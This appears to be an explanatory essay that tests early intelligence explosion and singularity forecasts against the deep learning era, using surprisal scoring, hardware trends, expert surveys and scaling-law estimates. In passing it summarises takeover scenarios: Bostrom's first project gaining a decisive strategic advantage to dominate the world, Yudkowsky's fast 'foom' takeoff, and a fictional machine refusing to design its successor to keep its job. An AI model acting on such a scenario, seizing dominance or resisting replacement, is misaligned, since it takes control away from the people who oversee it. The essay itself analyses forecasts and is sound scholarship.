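# How early intelligence explosion predictions fared against the deep learning era

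## What was predicted before 2015, and how can it be scored?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines able to design better machines produce ever more capable successors. The idea is about as old as AI research. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think, and the British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. Over the following decades, a small group of writers used the idea to make claims about how machine intelligence would arrive, who would build it, what it would be made of and how fast it would pass human ability. Deep learning has come to dominate AI since 2012, and its record is the first real test of their claims.

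### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Later writers mostly use "superintelligence" to mean nearly the same thing. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

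Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good accepted the economic point but replied that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no derivation for the factor of two, though his argument depends heavily on it to get from matching people to far exceeding them. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the improving, so that gains lead to further gains.

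The philosopher David Chalmers later put the reasoning into numbered steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. In paraphrase:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
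3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of will or deliberate prevention. He lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon" mean within decades, so hardly anything that happens by 2026 could count against his argument.

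Good's reasoning leaves a gap in the step from AI+ to AI++. Machines can improve with every generation and still improve little overall. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, even though every machine is more capable than its designer. An explosion needs gains that do not shrink too quickly. The argument also needs a single scale for comparing people and machines, and Chalmers adopts one as an acknowledged simplification.

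A separate argument concerns speed alone. Chalmers traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose processor speed doubles for every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop them at some point. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, since a machine may think faster without thinking any better.

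### The writers and what they expected

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and thought it would probably contain a large artificial neural net. Several of his successors reasoned mainly from computer hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated the brain's computing power in *Mind Children* (1988) and projected when machines would match it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Moravec's projection was ten to forty years away, and that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted it. Vinge himself expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Ray Kurzweil,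 an inventor, predicted human-level AI by 2030 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Chalmers, that date rests on an estimate of when engineers will be able to emulate an entire brain.

The most detailed claims come from a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued on a blog in late 2008 and on a stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges and a technical report that Yudkowsky added in 2013. According to Hanson's summary, both men thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed about what form it would take. Hanson thought whole brain emulation would probably come first. Technicians would scan a particular brain and run a working model of it, which he called an "em", on a computer. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson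 expected cheap copies of human minds to transform the economy quickly.

Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. He also expected takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level, to happen within weeks or hours and be confined to one AI system. He called such a takeoff "foom." Hanson gave a chance of under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he judged that Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

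Yudkowsky explained his reasoning with the example of a bond. If the holder spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly, y = mt. If the holder buys more bonds with it, the rate of growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. An AI that redesigns itself likewise feeds its output back into its input. Yudkowsky thought this process would either die out or explode, though he did not believe anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, had made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving. He considered steady progress at a human pace very unlikely, because he thought it would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

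Chalmers, more cautious than most, said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He saw software as the bottleneck. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's position relative to a superintelligent machine with that of gorillas relative to humans. He argued that the first project to build such a machine might gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, which he called a decisive strategic advantage.

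### The method that came to dominate

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. When the network classifies a photograph, its first layer multiplies the brightness of each pixel by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights. The last layer produces a score for each possible label. Before training, the weights are random, so the network labels photographs at random.

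Training repeats a short cycle. The engineers feed in an example whose correct label they know, and an error measure condenses the gap between the network's output and the correct label into one number, L. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight w, how much L would change if w rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

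w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η sets the size of the step. After many examples, the network can usually label photographs that were not in the training data, although nobody has written down what a cat looks like. Engineers can increase the number of weights, the quantity of data, and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. In a language model, the correct answer is the next piece of text, so ordinary writing supplies the examples and nobody has to label them.

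The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers had written their code for graphics processors, which let them train a far larger network than they otherwise could have. The training took about a week. In 2016 a program from Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's leading players at Go, a board game that computers had long struggled to play well. By then DeepMind's systems had also mastered several Atari video games and reduced the electricity costs of data centres. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* notes that DeepMind's researchers did not have to build a new architecture from scratch each time.

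From 2018 attention shifted to language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's BERT, which acquire most of their ability by predicting text in pretraining, the first stage of training. From 2024 companies added reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and agents, which use software tools for tasks with many steps.

### A rule for scoring

If a forecast gives a date and a clearly defined event, a scorer can simply check whether the event happened by then. Few of the early claims are that specific. A more general method is to compare how much the record since would have surprised someone who believed the claim with how much it would have surprised someone who believed the rival claim.

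When people state odds, the rule is exact. Someone who gives an event probability p is surprised by −log₂ p bits when it happens, which is one bit for an even chance and two bits for a one-in-four chance. Good used the same quantity to measure information in his 1965 essay, and Hanson used it during the debate. Hanson put the probability that the long historical pattern of growth he relied on would break at between a quarter and a half, so he said a break would surprise him by only one or two bits.

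If we treat Hanson's figures for the probability of a single AI's sudden rise to power as exactly 1% for himself and 10% for Yudkowsky, such a rise would have surprised Hanson by 6.6 bits and Yudkowsky by 3.3. If it never happens, Hanson's surprise is about 0.01 bits and Yudkowsky's about 0.15. Years without such a rise therefore barely separate the two men on this question. Yudkowsky's surprise so far should be even less than 0.15 bits, because neither man set a deadline that has passed.

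Most of the claims came without stated odds, so they can only be scored roughly. A claim has held up if the record would have surprised its believers little and its opponents much more. It has failed if the record would have surprised mainly its believers. The verdict is mixed if one part of the claim did well and another did badly, or if two fair readings give opposite results. A claim is untested if the record so far would look much the same whether it were true or false. These verdicts apply to individual claims, not to people's overall track records, which are disputed separately.

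Many of the central claims are hard to score because they are conditional. Muehlhauser (2012) argues that if people create human-level AI, vastly superhuman AI will probably follow. Such a claim cannot be shown false until its condition is met, and whether it has been met depends on the definition. Chalmers requires the ability of an average human, whereas Good requires a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. The AI systems of 2026 beat almost all people at some intellectual tasks and still depend on people for others, so the condition may be partly met for years, which a single scale of intelligence does not allow for.

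Some forecasts gave no date, which makes them harder to score. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, so its forecast cannot be called late. In the same statement, however, it suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight and that faster chips alone would not solve it, and this claim can be scored. Vinge gave specific years because critics had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. He said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

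Scorers need to split long scenarios into separate claims. Muehlhauser declined to tell detailed stories about the future because a story made of many probable steps can itself be improbable. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true, and a scorer who marks it false may be ignoring nine correct claims. Scorers also need to separate the different meanings of some terms. Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity", ranging from any rapid change with unpredictable results to a literal infinity of speed and intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, examines which quantity is supposed to grow in each version, whether its growth accelerates, and whether the acceleration produces a break in human history.

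The score for the claim that AI will come from a few insights can depend heavily on how the claim is read. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were missing, but elsewhere in the debate he said there might be only one or two important ones. Hanson replied to this line of thought by pointing to the history of technology, in which most useful tools also need thousands of small insights that accumulate among many builders and users. Yet Hanson had also listed, among their points of agreement, that hand-coded AI would rest on a few big insights and many little ones, so their disagreement was about the proportions.

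If the slogan is a claim about discovery, it means that a few advances account for most of the difference between the AI of 2008 and much more capable AI. A scorer can check this by listing the changes between successive systems and estimating how much of the improvement would be lost without the largest few. The estimate has to rest on the size of each contribution rather than the number of advances, because one person may count as a single insight what another counts as twenty.

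The slogan can also be read as a claim about design, meaning that the finished system is simple, such as one kind of network with a short description and no separate machinery for each subject. A scorer would check this by counting the system's distinct parts, regardless of how it was invented. A jet engine applies one basic idea with thousands of components, while a drug may be a small molecule that chemists found only after screening thousands of others. If AI resembles either of them, the two checks will disagree, and the slogan as people usually quote it can score no better than mixed.

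## Did the dated forecasts come true?

The early dated forecasts refer to three different events, so judging whether one came true requires knowing which event it was about. Some dates are for hardware, meaning a computer that performs as many operations per second as a human brain. Others are for human-level AI, and the rest are for the intelligence explosion or the superhuman machines that would set it off. Readers often confuse these events. Some have taken Moravec's *Mind Children* to predict human-level AI by 2010, but in the sentence they rely on, Moravec predicts only that enough computing power for a humanlike machine would be "available in a $10 million supercomputer" before then.

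### How a hardware trend became a date

Most of the forecasters used much the same calculation. They estimated how many operations per second a brain performs (B), looked up how many the best current computer could perform (C), and counted the doublings between the two. If computing power doubles every d years, the wait in years is

d × log₂(B / C)

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) forecast when computers would match the brain's processing power. At the end of 1997, the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Moravec had estimated the brain's capacity at 100 trillion by scaling up from the retina. The ratio is about 67, or six doublings, which take six years if computers double in power every twelve months and nine years if they double every eighteen. Bostrom expected the hardware between 2004 and 2008. Using a higher estimate of 10¹⁷ operations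 per second, enough to simulate each neuron separately, he arrived at 2015 to 2024. Raising the brain estimate tenfold adds only three to five years because the formula uses the estimate's logarithm.

Both these hardware dates held up. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations per second. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018.

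Moravec revised his dates several times, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs about a trillion operations per second. He thought engineers could match this in about ten years by connecting a million of the new single-chip computers, given a few billion dollars and an Apollo-scale effort. By the end of the decade he saw that nobody would pay for this, and he allowed about twenty years for a supercomputer to reach that speed. In the mid-1980s he based a new estimate on the retina, whose edge and motion detection seemed to need a billion operations per second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave ten trillion for the whole brain. From the falling cost of computing, he predicted that an affordable machine would be that fast between 2020 and 2030. In the 1990s he raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion, but costs had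 begun to fall faster, so the date stayed at about 2030.

In a 1998 paper carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec gave an economic reason for waiting for cheap machines, asking why anyone would devote a twenty-million-dollar computer to developing one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. The hardware arrived on time or early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations per second, and graphics cards costing under $1,000 reached that speed in the late 2010s. The economic argument has held up less well, since AI companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on the computers that train a single model because they can copy the trained model and sell its use to millions of people.

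Kurzweil's two dates also depend on hardware. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, compiled by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, reports that he based his 2029 date for human-level AI on hardware extrapolation and a belief that the understanding needed for the software was also growing exponentially. He based his date for the singularity on the amount of computing available. According to the essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations per second by the mid-2040s. At his estimate of 10¹⁶ per brain, that equals ten billion brains, or roughly all of humanity. A world that spent a trillion dollars a year on such machines would add a billion times humanity's computing capacity annually. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that he rejected the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough.

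Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second by 2045. Today, $1,000 of graphics hardware performs roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. To reach his target, computing per dollar would have to double about every six months. Bostrom assumed a doubling time of twelve to eighteen months in 1998, but Kurzweil expected the doubling time to shrink.

Yudkowsky's earliest date came from a 1996 essay that used Solomonoff's series of ever faster doublings. A blog post that quotes the passage, *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, shows that he put in then-current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate for the brain, and found that "the numbers match in: 2021". AI Impacts reads this as the date of the singularity. It could also mean that computers would equal the brain in 2021, and that the series would reach its limit four years later,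 in 2025. No singularity had happened by either date.

Vinge also relied on hardware. He wrote that if he was wrong, people would see hardware performance begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design. The speed of individual processors did stop rising quickly around 2005. But manufacturers responded by running more processors side by side, and total computing power kept growing, so the sign Vinge described did not clearly appear.

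### The dates and their status

Good was one of two forecasters who relied less on hardware. In 1965 he gave no date more specific than the twentieth century. In 1970, according to AI Impacts, he predicted 1993, give or take a decade. He based that date partly on cheap, fast components and the number of neurons in the brain, and partly on the chance that researchers would come to understand language.

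Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a full probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He put the most likely year at about 2025, the average at 2028, and the 90% range at 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011 he left this forecast unchanged and added that within eight years he expected a "proto-AGI" that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities separately, but no well-known system combined them all.

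| Forecaster | Made | Wording or estimate | Event | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century | Ultraintelligent machine, then explosion | Failed |
| Good | 1970 | 1993, give or take a decade | Human-level AI or similar | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Ten trillion operations per second for $10 million before 2010, for $1,000 by 2030 | Hardware | Came true early |
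| Vinge | 1993 | "Surprised" if before 2005 or after 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Singularity, on the usual reading | Failed |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 2004–2008 on a low estimate of the brain, 2015–2024 on a high one | Hardware | Came true |
| Bostrom | 1998 | A "case for" the first third of this century | Superintelligence | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2001–2002 | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | Singularity | Failed |
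| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Singularity | Open |
| Legg | 2009 | Most likely about 2025, average 2028 | Human-level AI | Open |

The hardware forecasts came true. Every forecast in the table that predicted human-level AI, a superhuman machine or an intelligence explosion by a date that has now passed was wrong. Good's 1965 forecast was only a mild miss, about one bit of surprise, because he had claimed little more than an even chance.

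Yudkowsky's second miss was worse. In the mailing-list message *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. He had moved his forecast earlier mainly because he believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI, a program that rewrites its own code until it is superintelligent, on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude, reasoning that a fast processor could do in sequence the work that the brain spreads across many slow neurons. A year later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a range of 2005 to 2020. He later explained that he had started from a best guess of 2008 to 2015 and widened it until earlier and later dates no longer seemed very likely. If that left a 10% chance of a date outside the range, the outcome had a surprisal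 of 3.3 bits.

Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That disclaimer covers the forecast for 2021 and the message of January 2001, but not the range of 2005 to 2020, which he posted on 22 January 2002.

Bostrom's 1998 paper presented a case for expecting superintelligence by 2033, and people who cite it as a prediction misread him. In a note added in 2008, he said that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that someone could also make a case against, and that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50% likely. If it has not arrived by then, he will have been right to doubt it.

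### How forecasters did as a group

The table lists only famous forecasters, and people often become famous for their boldest claims. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a wider sample. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 dates to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median where a source reported several experts. If a forecaster dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

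Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor results before they looked at the dates. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, but people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI usually get no such feedback. The predicted dates were scattered, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their distribution looked much like the others. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

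These results are weaker than people who cite them sometimes suggest. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering among experts weak evidence of a preference for that interval. The comparison with failed predictions also has a selection problem. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the group of fifteen leaves out every old prediction of a distant date. One person coded all the dates and counted forecasts of partial AI and of superintelligence as forecasts of human-level AI, so some of the scatter comes from people predicting different events.

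AI Impacts later reworked the dataset and divided the forecasters into narrower groups. Researchers who worked specifically on general AI gave considerably earlier dates than other AI researchers. The new analysis could not show which group was right, but it raised the possibility that people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field. If so, this self-selection would skew surveys of specialists toward earlier dates.

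Armstrong also organised two checks of Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil had described life in 2009 and 2019. Armstrong split the material on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers from the forum LessWrong to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with the middle grade for statements they could not decide. About 42% of the grades were "true" or "weakly true", while Kurzweil himself, in his own review, had counted 86% of his predictions for that year as correct or essentially correct. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019. About a quarter of those grades were "true" or "weakly true", and roughly half were plain "false".

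The fall between the two checks fits a remark in *Halfway to the Singularity* that few trends keep the same intensity for twenty years. The essay also finds Kurzweil weak at judging whether people will accept an invention. For example, he expected people to dictate most text by 2009. Dictation software existed by then, but most people still typed. Volunteers from a single forum are not neutral judges of such loosely worded predictions, and a prediction is graded "false" whether the technology arrives five years late or never. Still, the grades are a reason to give his longer-range dates, including 2029, less weight than his reputation for accuracy would suggest.

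### What experts expect, and what they mean by it

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer predictions in public. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies, a response rate of under a third. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

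People easily misread such figures. In a LessWrong discussion, *link will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, readers argued over a report that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level AI within ten years. One objected that the survey had actually found that half the researchers gave it at least a 10% chance by 2022. Another thought a chart in the survey supported the report. Both statements can be true, since the first counts the people who expect an early date and the second describes the typical respondent's odds. Either way, the passing of 2022 is weak evidence against the forecast, since the typical respondent had given human-level AI only a 10% chance by then.

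Despite the great advances in AI since Müller and Bostrom's survey, a newer survey produced later median dates than their 2040. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) expected it in 2047. These dates are later mainly, it seems, because the institute asked about something much harder. Its AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Müller and Bostrom's machine only has to match a typical worker in most jobs. The two surveys also had different respondents, so the gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The institute has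 suggested, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert underestimates progress.

The forecasting platform Metaculus shows the effect of definitions more clearly, because the same community answers two versions of the question. In July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The easier version requires one system to pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one adds a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The stricter definition moves the forecast back by about four years, and Kurzweil's 2029 and the end of Vinge's window in 2030 both fall between the two dates.

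Frontier Voices, in *Shane Legg*, reports that in December 2025 Legg still gave an even chance of AGI by 2028, sixteen years after he first named that year. He now applies the forecast to "minimal AGI", the lowest of three levels in his scheme, while in 2011 he wrote of human-level AGI. These are the same forecast only if a machine that can do what people typically do intellectually counts as human-level even when it falls short of the best of them.

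### Why the open windows are not yet hits

Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence will be wrong only if it has not appeared by the end of 2030. Some people would say the forecast has already come true. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about the flow of fluids. If the proof stands, the model did something that no mathematician had managed. But surpassing people in parts of mathematics meets only some of Vinge's description. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence in general, and he expected a runaway to follow it, possibly within days or months. He also allowed that such intelligence could arise through close links between people and computers, which makes it even harder to say when it has happened.

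Kurzweil's date has a similar difficulty. He has consistently said that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. The rules of Kurzweil's bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor call for interviews lasting hours. A scorer who accepts the short version could call the forecast correct four years early, but few people took the 2025 result as proof that human-level AI had arrived.

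A correct forecast would also deserve less credit than it might seem to. Someone in 1993 who expected the event within a century, but had no idea when, would have given Vinge's 26-year window a 26% chance and would be surprised by about two bits if it turned out right. That would count in Vinge's favour, but one such success could easily be luck, especially with so many people making predictions. If forecasters in every decade name a date about twenty years ahead, somebody will have named nearly the right year whenever human-level AI arrives.

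Several correct dates would not count as separate confirmations, because more than half of the 21 analyses in AI Impacts' list rest at least partly on hardware trends and would be right or wrong together. The formula also uses a logarithm, so forecasters whose estimates of the brain's computing power differ a thousandfold get dates only ten to fifteen years apart. A correct date would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had estimated the brain's computing power properly, or that the brain was the right standard.

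One date in Bostrom's 1998 paper looks right, but for the wrong reason. He offered "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy its basic principles. He doubted that backpropagation would be enough, because he said it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and he thought learning rules closer to the brain's own were more promising. The breakthrough in neural networks did come in 2012, but it came from AlexNet, a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons trained by backpropagation.

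## Did progress come from hardware or from new ideas?

AlexNet's main parts all predated it. Backpropagation and the layered image filters it used went back to the 1980s, and other researchers had already tried its simple nonlinear function. Yet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Graphics processors had made it practical to train a network of that size.

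Since the 1970s, AI researchers had disagreed about whether progress depends mainly on faster computers or on better ideas. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, argued in those years that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy said only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, and joked that they would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

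### What AI was supposed to be waiting for

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. A computer that performed one million instructions per second could follow a white spot on a mottled background, and one a hundred times faster could follow a road. At ten million instructions per second, programs that read print used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above a hundred million, programs appeared that learned typefaces from examples. Moravec correctly expected learning to matter more as computers became more powerful.

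Moravec estimated the retina's processing at a billion operations per second because it reports a million edges and movements ten times a second, and each report takes about 100 instructions. By 1998 he was scaling this up to the whole brain by volume rather than by the number of neurons. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ operations per second. He checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² operations per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

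In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He later used 10¹⁶, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The estimates differ largely because Moravec assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, while Kurzweil counted the activity at every connection.

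Yudkowsky thought such counts were irrelevant. In 2008 he guessed that someone who understood intelligence could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human one on a desktop computer from that year, or maybe even from 1996. He admitted he had no real numbers to support the guess. He reasoned that evolution had designed the brain poorly, since its slow neurons force it to do in parallel what a fast chip can do in sequence.

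Yudkowsky listed ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it. Several AI companies did roughly this a decade later. Yudkowsky granted that such a belief was not necessarily false, and he later wrote that he could not rule out a large agency developing AI on huge amounts of hardware. He still expected algorithms to matter most.

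Hanson thought most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. He gave new architectures, or overall designs, only a little of the credit, and he expected future machines to owe their abilities mainly to computing resources and accumulated knowledge. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but he considered even that nowhere near enough for one small project to overtake the world.

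### Bigger computers and the scaling laws

AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵. That is about forty million times as many operations in a little over ten years, or growth of slightly more than fivefold a year. This growth would have been very surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008, and much less so to someone who believed Hanson.

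Rising spending does not by itself show that the spending produced the progress. Better evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its makers enlarge the model and its training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

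L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the error no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The researchers fit A, B, α and β to the results of training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With those values, halving the error from the model's limited size takes about 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the error from limited data takes about 12 times as much text. Doing both takes roughly 90 times the compute. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a company can estimate how well a model will predict text before paying to train it. Moravec had pointed to a loose historical association between hardware and performance, and the scaling laws made that association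 precise for one kind of system. The laws describe only prediction error. Lower error usually comes with better performance on other tasks, but the formula does not predict which abilities a model will have.

The scaling laws are also ideas, since developers use them to decide how to spend extra compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into larger models and relatively little into more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction alone cuts the compute needed to reach a given error by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

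A bigger change came in 2017 with the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The leading earlier design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary. In a transformer, each piece of text can draw directly on any earlier piece, and during training the computer can process all the pieces at once, which suits graphics processors well. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer gave the same benefit as using 7.2 times more compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 46. In one translation test they cite, a transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a design from 2014. These results count against Hanson's view that new architecture deserves little credit, although that view fits AlexNet well.

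### Splitting the credit

Researchers can compare new ideas with hardware by measuring how much compute an idea saves. A method that reaches the same error with half the operations has the same effect as doubling the compute.

Ho and colleagues applied this to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They added terms to the scaling law that make each weight and each piece of text count for more each year, tried about 90 versions of the formula, and favoured those that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

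Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit between them is by logarithms. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Together they are equivalent to fifteen times more compute, and hardware's share is log 5 / log 15, or 59%. This share depends a good deal on the assumed rate of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth per year | Combined growth per year | Share from compute |
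|---|---|---|
| 1× (no progress) | 5× | 100% |
| 1.8× | 9× | 73% |
| 3× | 15× | 59% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% |
| 50× | 250× | 29% |

Across nearly the whole range of estimates that Ho and colleagues give, compute supplies between about half and three quarters of the growth. They estimate that from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress was equivalent to 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute's share of the growth was therefore 58%. They also divided up the improvement in the models' predictions by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This method attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to compute.

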